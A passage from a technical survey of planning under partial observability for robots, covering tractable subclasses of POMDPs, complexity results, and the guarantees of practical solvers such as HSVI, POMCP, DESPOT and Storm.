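The robots in the undecidability proofs observe nothing, and the formula game behind the PSPACE result includes a clause that no sensor ever reveals. Real robots usually have better sensors, and some move predictably, so researchers have looked for conditions that exclude the robots in the proofs but still cover useful ones. Some conditions make it possible to approximate the best chance of reaching a target when there is no time limit, and others make planning with a deadline much faster.

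### Sensors that sometimes show the exact state

In a revealing POMDP, every visit to a state has a positive probability of producing a signal that identifies the state with certainty. The probability may be tiny, and the other readings may be useless. In an earlier example, the corridor robot had a sensor that shows the correct letter half the time and nothing otherwise. That model is revealing if a letter can appear after every action, not only after a look.

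Each such signal reduces the robot's belief to a single state. With these signals, the proof that no algorithm can approximate the reachability value, which uses Gimbert and Oualhadj's machine, would fail. The proof depends on the writer of the plan not knowing whether the machine is on the left, on the right or back at the start. If the machine occasionally showed its state, the writer could apply *sim* until a signal appeared, and apply the deciding *check* only after the signal "left". The machine would then accept with probability 1 for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so its value would no longer jump at 1/2.

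For general POMDPs, no algorithm can decide whether a robot can achieve a parity objective with probability 1, because the robot may have to gather stronger and stronger evidence forever. In a revealing POMDP, the robot can wait until it knows its state for certain, and whether it can reach that certainty depends only on which events are possible. An algorithm can therefore track the finite set of belief supports instead of the infinite set of beliefs. Belly and colleagues used this reduction in 2025 to show that the decision problem is EXPTIME-complete for revealing POMDPs.

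*Revealing POMDPs* extends the result from certainty to probabilities. It proves that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of achieving any parity objective, and that there is always a policy that attains this probability rather than only approaching it.

The proof first considers a robot that must reach a target state and know that it is there. An action is "reliable" if taking it does not lower the best achievable probability of success, and every belief has at least one reliable action. A robot that picks among its reliable actions at random will eventually learn either that it has reached a target or that it no longer can. The chance of learning this within a fixed number of steps never falls below a positive minimum, so the probability that the robot has learned neither shrinks geometrically. The best achievable probability of success is therefore nearly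 the same with a long enough deadline as with none, and an algorithm can compute it for a given deadline by working through a finite sample of beliefs. For parity objectives, the targets are the states from which the robot can achieve its goal with probability 1.

Revealing sensors help less when the robot has a deadline and the question is whether its expected reward reaches an exact threshold. Bovy, Probine and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) that this problem is still PSPACE-hard. They penalize the robot for failing in the formula game and show it the true state with probability 1/2 at each step. The robot may never see the state during the run, so to keep its expected penalty at zero it must play perfectly even then, which is possible only if the formula is true.

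The problem is only NP-complete if every reading either shows the exact state or is blank. Basich, Peterson and Zilberstein introduced these "semi-observable" models at a robotics conference in 2022. The robot needs to remember only the last state it saw, when it saw it, and the current time, because it follows a fixed sequence of actions between sightings. With 100 states and 50 steps, a complete policy is a table of at most 250,000 entries, so an algorithm can quickly check a guessed policy.

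### Actions whose outcome the robot can track

Fijalkow and colleagues instead limit how a robot can lose information. They call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation that follows determine the next state. Transitions may still be random, but the observation must show which outcome occurred. The robot's belief support therefore never grows, and once the robot knows its state, it will always know it.

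The corridor robot does not meet this condition, because crossing fails 10% of the time and returns a blank either way. A switch in the doorway that registers whether the robot has gone through would fix this. The robot might still be unsure which corridor it is in, but crossing would not add to its uncertainty. After a successful crossing, a belief of 0.94 in corridor A would become a belief of 0.94 in corridor B. Without the switch, the belief in corridor B after an attempt is only 0.85.

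The class includes the tiger problem, provided that opening a door ends the game. It also includes quasi-deterministic POMDPs, in which actions have deterministic effects but readings are noisy. If the readings are also deterministic, the POMDP is called deterministic. Only finitely many beliefs can then occur, and an algorithm can treat them as the states of an ordinary MDP.

Some easy problems fall outside the class. For example, a robot may observe its exact position one step late, so it must choose each move before observing the result of the last one. A planner can still solve this problem as an ordinary MDP whose state records the last position observed and the actions taken since.

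Gimbert and Oualhadj's machine is not posterior-deterministic, because *sim* can either leave it on the left or return it to the start, with no observation to show which. Fijalkow and colleagues proved that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every posterior-deterministic POMDP to any desired precision.

### How the tree algorithm works

The algorithm builds a tree of the robot's possible futures. Each belief branches into the available actions, and each action into the observations that may follow. A simple version would stop at some depth and compute two bounds. The lower bound counts only the branches that have reached the target, while the upper bound also counts every undecided branch as a success.

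These bounds may never meet. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup that is equally likely to be in the left or the right cupboard. It can look any number of times, and each reading is correct 80% of the time, but it may open only one cupboard. If the cup is there, the robot grasps it 90% of the time on the left but only 50% on the right, where the shelf is higher. The best success probability is 0.45 with no looks, 0.56 with one and about 0.59 with two. These lower bounds rise toward the true value of 0.7. The upper bound stays at 1, because the tree always has a branch on which the robot is still looking.

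Fijalkow and colleagues add three operations that remove such endless branches.

A *split* applies when the robot can stay in a situation indefinitely and learn something by staying. In the cupboard example, by looking repeatedly, the robot can become as confident as it likes about where the cup is, so the value is the same as if it were told. The algorithm replaces the endless looking with two branches, one for each cupboard, and immediately gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

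An *exit* applies when the robot can stay but learns nothing. Suppose the corridor robot's letter sensor is broken but the switch in the doorway works, and the robot believes with probability 0.6 that it is in corridor A. It can cross back and forth forever, but each crossing only swaps the two probabilities, so its belief in A is always 0.6 or 0.4. In general, only finitely many beliefs can occur in such a loop. The algorithm pairs each of them with every action that leaves the loop and keeps the best pair. In this example, the best choice is to drive when the belief in A is 0.6, which gives a value of 0.6.

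A *cut* applies when a state becomes very unlikely but never impossible. Suppose a camera spots the cup in 10% of its views if the cup is in the room, and never otherwise. Each view without the cup lowers the probability that the cup is there, but never to 0. The algorithm drops any state whose probability falls below ε/(2|Q|), where ε is the permitted error and |Q| is the number of states. With four states and a permitted error of 0.01, this threshold is 0.00125. If the odds start even, the probability that the cup is in the room falls below the threshold after 64 views without the cup.

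Splits and cuts both remove states from the belief support, and no action in a posterior-deterministic POMDP can enlarge the support. Each branch can therefore contain at most |Q| − 1 splits and cuts combined. The number of exits has no limit, but Fijalkow and colleagues show that the undecided part of the tree still shrinks by a constant factor over a fixed number of levels, so the two bounds converge.

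The tree's depth can be doubly exponential in the size of the problem, and its number of nodes triply exponential, so distinguishing a value of at least v + ε from a value below v is in 3EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in triply exponential time. Such an algorithm is infeasible for large problems in the worst case, but the theorem shows that the problem is computable for this class of POMDPs, which it is not for POMDPs in general.

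### One of several known worlds

Sometimes a robot can see its own state but does not know exactly how its world works. For example, the floor may be dry or wet for the whole run, which affects how far the robot slides. A multiple-environment MDP models this as a list of MDPs with the same states and actions, where one MDP is the real one.

If the designers give each environment a probability, the result is a POMDP whose hidden part, the environment, never changes. Bordais and Raskin call this the "prior" version in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026). This POMDP is posterior-deterministic, so the tree algorithm applies. The robot learns which environment it is in by acting. A transition that is possible in only one environment identifies it at once, and repeating actions reveals small differences in probability.

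Designers may have no basis for such probabilities and may instead want a policy that does well even in the worst environment. That problem is not a POMDP, and its best policies may need to act at random. Suppose a prize is on the left in one environment and on the right in the other, and the robot gets one try. Any fixed choice fails in one environment, but choosing by coin toss gives a 50% chance of success in both.

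Bovy and colleagues compared this worst-case problem with ordinary planning for robots with a deadline. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the expected reward can reach a given threshold.

| What the robot observes | One environment | Worst of several environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full state | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Partial readings, with nothing random in actions or sensors | NP-complete | NP-complete |
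| The state or a blank, with the same chance of a blank everywhere | NP-complete | NP-complete if only that chance differs |
| The state or a blank, with a chance that depends on the state | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any readings, with some chance of seeing the exact state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any readings | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The biggest jump is for robots that see the full state, and it occurs even if the environments differ only in the labels the robot sees, as if a building's room numbers had been shuffled. The proof again uses the formula game. Each environment gives every clause its own set of labels, but which clause gets which set differs between environments. The robot therefore cannot tell from the labels which clause it faces, so its choices must work for every clause.

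Robots that observe nothing avoid this jump because a random choice among several environments without observations is itself an environment without observations. With n environments, at least one optimal policy picks at random from at most n fixed sequences of actions. An algorithm can guess those sequences and then find the best mixture in polynomial time by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints.

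Extra memory can make planning easier. Bovy and colleagues studied blind robots whose controllers have a limited number of memory states and can also base their actions on the time. If there are at least as many memory states as environments, finding a good enough controller is NP-complete, because the controller has room to store a best policy. If the number of memory states is only guaranteed to be at least 90% of the number of environments, the problem becomes complete for the existential theory of the reals (ETR-complete).

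### Sensors that are always somewhat informative

For robots with a deadline, a useful condition is that every reading carries some information about the state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, built on a condition of this kind that Even-Dar and colleagues had introduced in 2007. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, for every two beliefs b and c, at every step,

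Σₒ |Pr(o | b) − Pr(o | c)| ≥ γ · Σₛ |b(s) − c(s)|.

The right side measures how much the two beliefs differ, and the left side measures how much the readings they predict differ. The condition requires that different beliefs predict noticeably different readings. The corridor robot's 80% sensor has γ = 0.6 if it gives a reading at every step. For example, beliefs that assign corridor A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 differ by 0.8 in total. They predict an "A" reading with probabilities 0.5 and 0.74, so the predicted readings differ by 0.48 in total, which is 0.6 × 0.8. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2, however many states there are.

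The condition places no limits on how the robot moves. Golowich and colleagues see this as a practical advantage because engineers can often add or improve sensors but cannot change how the world behaves.

Observability helps because it makes old information lose its value. Imagine two robots that receive the same readings, one starting with the correct belief and the other with no idea where it is. Golowich and colleagues proved that after t steps, the expected difference between their beliefs is at most

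S · (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ,

where S is the number of states. With ten states and γ = 1/2, this falls below 0.01 after 108 steps. A planner can therefore ignore everything except a window of recent actions and readings and still come close to the best possible reward.

The length of the window grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so the algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time. Its number of steps is at most

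H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε) / γ⁴),

where H is the horizon, O and A are the numbers of observations and actions, ε is the permitted error and C is a constant. Quasipolynomial functions such as n^(log n) grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than exponentials. For n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

A polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. If it is true, the exponent in the running time must grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, even when γ is constant, and also grow as γ shrinks.

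Golowich and colleagues proved, again assuming the hypothesis, that planning can still take close to exponential time under the weaker condition that any two *states* produce different readings. This condition can hold even when γ is 0. Suppose the hidden state consists of two switches, and at each step the sensor shows the position of one of them, picked at random. Any two states produce clearly different readings, but an even mixture of "both on" and "both off" predicts exactly the same readings as an even mixture of "only the first on" and "only the second on".

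### Guessing the state from a single reading

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, found a weaker condition that still allows quasipolynomial-time planning. A decoder sees only the latest reading and guesses the state, possibly at random. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. The pair of switches is 0.5-decodable, because the sensor shows one switch and the decoder can toss a coin for the other. More generally, a POMDP is 1/m-decodable if every reading could come from at most m states, because a decoder can pick one of them uniformly at random.

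A correct guess makes everything before it irrelevant. The chance that L guesses in a row are all wrong is roughly (1 − ρ)ᴸ, which is at most e^(−ρL). To keep this below δ, the planner needs a memory of about

L ≈ ln(1/δ) / ρ

steps. For ρ = 0.25 and δ = 0.001, this is 6.91 / 0.25, or about 28 steps. (Solving 0.75ᴸ ≤ 0.001 directly gives 25.)

The robot does not know which of its guesses were right, so the algorithm keeps the last L actions, readings and guesses, along with a probability for each possible time of the most recent correct guess. For each possible time, the algorithm takes the guess made then as the true state and uses the later actions and readings to compute what the robot's present belief would be. The overall belief is the average of these beliefs, weighted by the probabilities. Anything older than L steps matters only through the weights, which the algorithm rounds so that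 there are finitely many cases to consider.

This works even if the robot's belief depends on the distant past. Dobson and colleagues describe a world with two groups of n states, in which the robot never leaves its group. Half the readings narrow the state down to two candidates, one from each group, so a decoder can succeed at least a quarter of the time. Only the other readings give evidence about the group, and they behave like a slightly biased coin. With n = 10,000, the coin comes up heads 50.25% of the time in one group and 49.75% in the other. The robot must combine tens of thousands of readings to learn its group, so no short window of readings would reproduce its belief.

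To guarantee its error bound, the algorithm needs a longer memory than the simple estimate gives: L = (2/ρ) · ln(4H²/ε), or the whole horizon if that is shorter. If the robot can earn up to one point per step over 1,000 steps, the permitted total error is one point, and ρ is again 0.25, then L is 122. Even with only two states, two actions and two readings, there are 8¹²², or about 10¹¹⁰, possible memory contents. Like the tree algorithm, this one shows how the difficulty grows but is not a practical planner.

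Dobson and colleagues proved that every γ-observable POMDP is at least γ²/9-decodable, so their theorem covers the earlier one, though with a different running time. The lower bound from the exponential time hypothesis carries over too. (They credit ChatGPT with suggesting the main proof strategy for a narrower case, which they then generalized.)

Both theorems apply to planning over a fixed number of steps. They also help with discounted rewards, because a planner can cut the horizon short while losing little reward. Neither theorem covers a robot with no time limit for reaching its target.

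### Which robots meet the conditions?

Consider a robot looking for a cup in a building with 20 rooms. If the robot can see where it is and nobody moves the cup, the problem is posterior-deterministic because the only hidden fact never changes. But the problem is not very decodable, because seeing no cup in one room leaves 19 others, and a decoder with only this view can do little better than guess among them at random. With ρ at about 0.05, even the simple estimate gives a memory of about 140 steps. If someone may carry the cup to another room unseen, the problem is not posterior-deterministic either.

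Undetected wheel slip breaks posterior determinism, however rare it is, because the same action and observation can then lead to two different places. Even a 1% chance per move adds up to a 63% chance of at least one slip in 100 moves. But if a camera recognizes the robot's location from a single image at least a quarter of the time, wherever the robot is, the model is 0.25-decodable and the slips do not matter. An encoder that registered each slip and its result would restore posterior determinism.

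Places that look alike are a problem for observability. The office robot at the start could not tell which of two floors it was on. If the floors produce identical readings, γ is 0, because the beliefs "first floor" and "second floor" predict the same readings. Decodability falls only by half, because a decoder that guesses the floor at random is right half the time.

A robot with crude sensors and many possible positions cannot be very decodable. For each reading, the decoder divides a total probability of 1 among the states, so its success rates over all states add up to at most the number of different readings. With 10,000 positions and 20 possible readings, ρ is at most 0.002, and the simple estimate gives a memory of about 3,450 steps. Observability is stricter, because it fails whenever there are fewer readings than states.

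Numbered wall markers could make a model revealing, but only if the robot has some chance of reading a marker in every state it can enter and never misreads one. Even one stretch of corridor without markers violates this condition.

An engineer can check most of these conditions from the model:

- For revealing and posterior-deterministic POMDPs, a computer only has to go through the table of transitions and observations and see which entries are zero.
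- For a multiple-environment MDP with a prior, it also has to confirm that the robot sees everything except the environment, and that the environment never changes.
- For decodability, linear programming finds the best decoder and the largest ρ in polynomial time.
- For observability, computing the largest γ is NP-hard, as Dobson and colleagues proved by a reduction from a problem about cutting networks in two.

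"Polynomial" here refers to the number of states, not to the length of a compact description.

Most examples in these papers are small and illustrate a definition or support a proof, such as the tiger problem and the sensor that reports a random state half the time. They do not show how often robot engineers' models meet the conditions, or with what values of ρ and γ. A model can also meet the conditions without describing the robot accurately. If an engineer leaves out wheel slip, for example, the model may be posterior-deterministic, but the tree algorithm will then approximate the value for a robot whose wheels never slip.

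## How do planners in use cope, and what do they guarantee?

No planner avoids the worst case on every problem. Planners in use solve only part of the full problem. They start from one known belief, consider only beliefs the robot is likely to reach, and return the best plan found when time runs out.

The bottleneck is usually computing a policy, not tracking the belief. According to *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011), robots around 1999 could already update beliefs over a million states in real time, but computing exact optimal policies seemed infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

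### Backing up a few beliefs

Exact algorithms store the value of each useful plan as a line over beliefs (or as a plane, if there are more than two states). To extend the plans by one step, they consider every action and every way of assigning a stored plan to each possible reading. With three actions, 20 readings and two stored plans, this gives 3 × 2²⁰ new plans, or about three million. Many of these are useless, but identifying them also takes time.

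Point-based value iteration, which Joelle Pineau and colleagues introduced in 2003, keeps only the best new plan at each of a limited set of sampled beliefs. Its basic step is called a backup. For example, the corridor robot's planner might start with two plans and a discount factor of 0.95. "Drive now" is worth 10 points in corridor A and −100 in corridor B. "Look forever" is worth −20 in both, because each look loses 1 point and 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. At a belief of 0.8 in A, driving is worth −12, which is more than looking forever, so the current estimate there is −12.

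The backup tries each action at this belief, followed by the best stored plan for each reading. If the robot looks and reads "A", its belief rises to 0.94 and "drive now" is best. If it reads "B", its belief falls to 0.5 and "look forever" is best. The resulting plan is worth

- in A: −1 + 0.95 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20)) = 2.8
- in B: −1 + 0.95 × (0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × (−20)) = −35.2

At a belief of 0.8 this averages −4.8, which is better than driving (−12) or crossing (−20), so the planner stores the new line. The line also raises the estimate at beliefs that were not sampled, for example from −20 to −8.6 at 0.7. Later backups replace "look forever" with a better plan.

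Every stored line is the value of a plan the robot could carry out, so the estimate is always a lower bound on the best discounted reward. How far below the best it can be depends on how densely the sampled beliefs cover the rest. Let δ be the largest distance from any belief to the nearest sampled one, measured by adding up the differences in probability over all states. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* proves that, at any horizon, the error is at most

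(R_max − R_min) · δ / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step. For the corridor robot this is 110δ/0.0025, or 44,000δ. Guaranteeing an error of one point would therefore take about 44,000 evenly spaced beliefs, for a problem with two corridors. With more states the number grows exponentially.

In practice far fewer are enough, because δ only has to cover the beliefs the robot can reach. *Perseus* (2011), which describes a variant that backs up only some sampled beliefs each round, argues that reachable beliefs usually occupy a small, low-dimensional part of the belief space. The choice of samples matters a lot. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* compared five ways of choosing them. Drawing beliefs at random worked reasonably well with fewer than about 20 states but poorly with more than 100. The best method simulated the robot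 one step ahead and added the beliefs that most reduced the error bound.

### Closing the gap from both sides

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) keeps an upper bound as well as a lower one, because a lower bound alone does not show when to stop. It searches where the two are far apart. In *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012, first appeared in 2004), Smith and Simmons proved that the method is sound and converges. On some benchmarks, HSVI was more than 100 times faster than competing methods.

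A simple upper bound is what the robot could earn if it saw everything. For the corridor robot, that is 10 points in A and about 8.3 in B, where it would have to cross first. At a belief of 0.8 that the robot is in A, the upper bound is 9.7, and the lower bound from the two original plans is −12.

HSVI tries the action with the highest upper bound, because either the action is good or exploring it will lower the bound. Here the upper bounds are 8.2 for looking, 7.3 for crossing and −12 for driving, so it tries looking. It then chooses which reading to follow by multiplying the gap between the bounds after each reading by the probability of that reading. (The actual rule first subtracts a tolerance from each gap.) This gives 0.68 × 6.4 = 4.3 for "A" and 0.32 × 29.2 = 9.3 for "B". The search follows "B", although it is the less likely reading, because its weighted gap is larger. On the way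 back, it updates both bounds at every belief it visited.

Discounting ensures that each such trial ends. The search tolerates a gap of ε/γᵗ at depth t, since an error t steps away counts for only γᵗ as much at the start. With ε = 0.1, the tolerance reaches 1.3 points after 50 steps and exceeds every gap in this problem after about 110. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012), which describes a version of HSVI up to a thousand times faster, states the guarantee that the policy loses at most ε compared with the best policy from the initial belief. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (2013) credits Satia and Lave with showing as early as 1973 that a finite search is enough for discounted problems.

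### Planning while the robot runs

Some problems have so many states that a planner can't store even one line. For these, online planners search ahead from the current belief, take one action, and search again after the next reading, instead of computing a full policy.

POMCP, published by David Silver and Joel Veness in 2010, needs only a simulator. It represents the belief by a collection of sampled states, called particles. Each simulation starts from one particle, follows a tree of actions and readings, and ends with a quick playout beyond the edge of the tree. At each point in the tree, the planner picks the action with the highest

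average reward so far + c · √(ln N / n),

where N counts the simulations that have reached this point, n counts those that tried the action, and c is a constant. Suppose that c = 10 and that, out of 100 simulations, 85 looked and averaged −5, ten drove and averaged −12, and five crossed and averaged −9. The scores are −2.7 for looking, −5.2 for driving and 0.6 for crossing. The next simulation therefore crosses, because five trials are too few to dismiss it.

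Silver and Veness proved that, for discounted rewards, these averages approach the best achievable values as the number of simulations grows, but their result gives no error bound for any particular number of simulations. Rare dangers are a particular problem. If the belief assigns a probability of 0.1% to a dangerous state, a sample of 500 particles misses it 61% of the time, and the planner then acts as if the danger did not exist.

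DESPOT instead samples a few hundred scenarios in advance, each with a starting state and all the random outcomes to come, and builds a tree containing only what happens in those scenarios. With three actions, 20 readings and a depth of ten steps, the full tree has about 6 × 10¹⁷ branches, while a tree for 500 scenarios has at most 30 million. A plan may do well in the sampled scenarios by chance and poorly in others, so the planner penalizes large plans. *DESPOT* (2016) proves that the result is near-optimal if a small near-optimal policy exists. In the experiments, the planner handled POMDPs with up to 10⁵⁶ states, and on these large problems it matched and sometimes outperformed POMCP. Nobody can compute the best achievable reward for models of that size, so planners can only be compared with each other.

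### Motion planning with a limit on risk

Planners for continuous motion often represent the robot's belief about its position as a normal distribution, with a best estimate and a spread around it. If motion and sensing are linear with normally distributed errors, the spread along a planned path doesn't depend on the sensor readings. A planner can therefore compute the spread before the robot moves, and prefer routes that pass landmarks.

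Suppose a robot drives five meters along a wall, aiming to stay 30 cm away. Its position error has a standard deviation of 5 cm at the start, and each meter adds 25 cm² of variance. After five meters the standard deviation is 12.2 cm, and the probability of being past the wall is 0.7%. If the robot instead sees a landmark after three meters, measures its position with a standard deviation of 5 cm and corrects its course, the standard deviation at the end is 8.4 cm and the probability of being past the wall is about 0.02%.

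A planner can limit the risk of the whole path by adding up the risks at checkpoints. With a checkpoint at every meter, the total is 1.2% without the landmark and 0.2% with it. The sum is never lower than the probability of a collision at at least one checkpoint, whether or not the errors are independent. But it may be much too high, since a robot too close to the wall at one checkpoint is probably too close at the next. The planner may therefore reject paths that are safe enough.

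This guarantees a limit on the risk of the chosen path if the errors are normally distributed and the checkpoints are close enough together. It does not show that the path is the best one. A planner that commits to one route also excludes policies that would choose between routes after a sensor reading.

### When the goal is a probability

The discounted solvers are fast, so it is tempting to use them for reaching a target as well, with one point for arrival and a discount factor close to 1. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, tested this with SARSOP, a leading point-based solver. On a 20-by-20 grid where the best probability of success is between 0.782 and 0.783, they got these bounds:

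| Discount factor | SARSOP's bounds |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.028 to 0.049 |
| 0.99 | 0.332 to 0.38 |
| 0.999 | 0.709 to 0.721 |
| 0.99999 | 0.781 to 0.782 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 to 1 |

The bounds in the first row are correct for the discounted reward, but 0.049 is not an upper bound on the probability of arriving. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 helps until the search stops converging. On a smaller refueling problem whose true value is 0.672, a discount factor of 0.99999 left the bounds at 0.20 and 0.98.

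PRISM and Storm, two programs for checking models that involve chance, bound the undiscounted probability directly. For an upper bound, they place a grid over the beliefs and estimate the value at any other belief by interpolating between grid points. The estimate is never too low, because interpolating amounts to telling the robot which of the nearby grid beliefs it is in, and extra information can only help it. For example, the robot that fetches a cup from one of two cupboards succeeds with probability 0.45 if it cannot look first. A grid with only the two certain beliefs gives an upper bound of 0.7, and adding the belief that both cupboards are equally likely lowers the bound to 0.45. But grids grow quickly. With ten states, a grid has 92,378 points if the probabilities are in steps of 0.1, and about ten million if they are in steps of 0.05.

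For a lower bound, Storm explores the beliefs reachable from the start up to some limit. At each belief where it stops, it uses the value of a simple policy the robot could follow from there. PRISM instead evaluates the policy derived from its grid. The upper and lower bounds are both sound, so the true value always lies between them. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that the bounds are not guaranteed to converge in general. No method could make them converge on every POMDP, because that would give an algorithm for approximating the reachability value, and no such algorithm exists.

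The tools can fail even on small models. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, ran them with a one-hour time limit and 32 GB of memory. PRISM failed on a grid of length 4 when the belief grid's resolution exceeded 11, and Storm ran out of memory on a refueling problem of length 10 at resolutions above 5. They also tested PAYNT, which searches for small finite-memory controllers and so gives only lower bounds. Giving the controllers a little memory improved them greatly, but PAYNT timed out for every controller size above five.

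HSVI-RP, by Ho and colleagues, adapts HSVI to undiscounted probabilities. Without discounting, the tolerance no longer grows with depth, so a trial can loop forever. The upper bounds can also get stuck. If the robot can move back and forth between two beliefs, each may keep an upper bound of 1 only because the other has one. HSVI-RP merges repeated beliefs into a graph, steers away from loops, and regularly recomputes the upper bounds starting from low values, so that each bound must come from some belief at the edge of the explored region. Its lower bound converges to the true value if some finite-memory policy is optimal, but its upper bound may not converge.

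Their tests had a two-hour limit. SAYNT, listed in the table, combines Storm and PAYNT and also gives only lower bounds.

| Problem | PRISM | SAYNT, lower bound | Storm, upper bound | HSVI-RP | Time for HSVI-RP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crypt 4 | 0.33 to 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.33 | 16 seconds |
| Grid-avoid 20 | No result | 0.667 | 1.0 | 0.782 to 0.783 | 33 seconds |
| Refuel 8 | No result | 0.445 | 0.509 | 0.445 to 0.446 | 20 seconds |
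| Drone 4-1 | No result | 0.890 | 0.942 | 0.884 to 0.957 | 2 hours |
| Refuel 20 | No result | 0.204 | 0.999 | 0.328 to 0.999 | 23 minutes |

On Refuel 8, Storm used 11 million beliefs to compute its upper bound, while HSVI-RP computed a much tighter one with about 3,700. But on Refuel 20, every method's bounds are so loose that the robot's best achievable success rate could be anywhere from a third to almost 100%. For the drone, the best bounds come from combining two other tools, which put the value between 0.890 and 0.942.

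The number of states in a POMDP is a poor predictor of how hard it is to solve. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. The POMDP has 22,469 states and 546 observations, yet Storm's two bounds on the winning probability agree at 0.63135. The players cannot see the trees, but they can count what they have picked, so they know what fruit remains. In a variant where someone secretly steals fruit before the game, the bounds still agree, at 0.65986, compared with 0.66574 for players who see everything.

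When a planner's upper and lower bounds meet, the value they give is exact only for the model. When Volk and colleagues allowed each dice probability to be off by 1/36, the best chance of winning the fully visible game ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. Badings and colleagues warn that optimal policies are usually very sensitive to such small changes. They describe models that give a range for each probability, which let planners plan for the worst case within those ranges.

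### Goals with several parts

Linear temporal logic is a standard notation for goals such as "visit both stations infinitely often, but bump into them only finitely often". In *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (2014), Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues built what they describe as the first practical solver for such goals. It decides whether some finite-memory controller achieves the goal with probability 1 and, if so, outputs one.

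That problem is EXPTIME-complete, and a direct implementation solved none of their examples. Their own implementation worked because it stores information only about the states the robot might currently be in, called the belief support. Its running time is therefore exponential in the size of the largest belief support instead of the total number of states. It solved a rover problem with 3,921 states in 15 seconds. A maze with 263 states, where the robot gets no feedback outside a few marked areas, took ten minutes for the hardest of its goals.

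*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) seeks the highest probability of success instead of certainty, and combines this kind of analysis with POMCP. The program first looks for belief supports from which some policy achieves the goal with probability 1. If the robot's belief contains one or more of these supports, the program scores the belief by the largest probability it assigns to any one of them. It cannot add their probabilities, because the policy that works for one support may fail for another. At any point the robot can stop searching and switch to the policy for the most probable support, with the score as a guaranteed lower bound on its probability of success.

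In one example, the robot ends up assigning probability 0.8 to being in a state from which success is certain and 0.2 to being in a forbidden state, so its guaranteed probability of success is 0.8. An earlier method, which scored each state separately as if the robot could see which one it was in, reported a probability of 1 for the same problem, but its policy never succeeded.

Their largest test had 43,200 states, counting the memory needed to track the goal, and took about six minutes. Such a planner's lower bound on the probability of success can be well below what is achievable. On a 50-by-50 grid with traps, the bound was 0.530 for reaching a goal infinitely often without hitting a trap, but only 0.334 for reaching the same goal once. Any policy that does the first also does the second, so the second figure should be at least as high. Zhou and colleagues explain that the second task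 had the larger model and needed more simulations. On the 120-by-120 grid, the bounds were 0.058 and 0.000, the second of which is valid but uninformative.

### Robots that run no planner

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model instead of searching for a plan. The model is a neural network, usually trained on recorded demonstrations, that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In the terms used here, it is a policy. It chooses each action in one pass through the network, however long the task is, so the robot avoids the computation that planning requires while it runs.

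The hardness results still limit what the network can achieve. If standard conjectures hold, no network can read the description of every POMDP and quickly pick near-optimal actions, because it would then be an efficient planning algorithm. Household tasks may be much easier than this general problem, but the network gives no upper bound on how well a better policy could do, and no proof that its own policy is close to optimal.

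Lack of memory is a more immediate concern. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, acts only on the current image and the instruction, so a robot running it cannot use what it saw earlier, such as which drawer it has already searched. If the corridor robot has no memory and drives after every "A", crosses after every "B" and looks whenever it gets a blank, it reaches the dock 85% of the time from even odds. A robot that counts to a lead of three gets there 99.1% of the time. Acting randomly can recover part of the difference. If the memoryless robot usually looks again after an "A" and only rarely drives, its success rate approaches 94%.

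Designers can give a network memory by feeding it earlier images or by using a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Badings and colleagues list recurrent networks as one way to represent POMDP policies. Memory makes good policies possible, but training may not find them.

Trials can measure how often a learned policy succeeds, but a success rate alone doesn't show how much better a policy could do. In the corridor, 85% is poor, because other policies come arbitrarily close to 100%. If the robot with the two cupboards may look as often as it likes before its one try, 69% is nearly optimal, because no policy can exceed 70%.

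## Is checking a given robot as hard as planning for it?

Planning is undecidable because a planner has to consider every possible policy, but a finished robot follows only one. If that policy has finite memory and the model of the world is finite, a computer can calculate the robot's chance of success exactly. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues write in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments* that formal verification can at best approximate a robot's performance, because the underlying problem is undecidable. That is true of some verification problems, but not of the basic one described here.

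### A controller that leaves nothing to choose

Suppose a robot is trying to dock with its charger. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, misses harmlessly with probability 0.08 and ends in a crash with probability 0.02. After a harmless miss, the robot tries again. Let x be the probability that it eventually docks. It can dock either on this attempt or after a miss that leaves it where it started, so

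x = 0.90 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.90 / 0.92 ≈ 0.978.

The number of attempts has no limit, but one equation covers them all.

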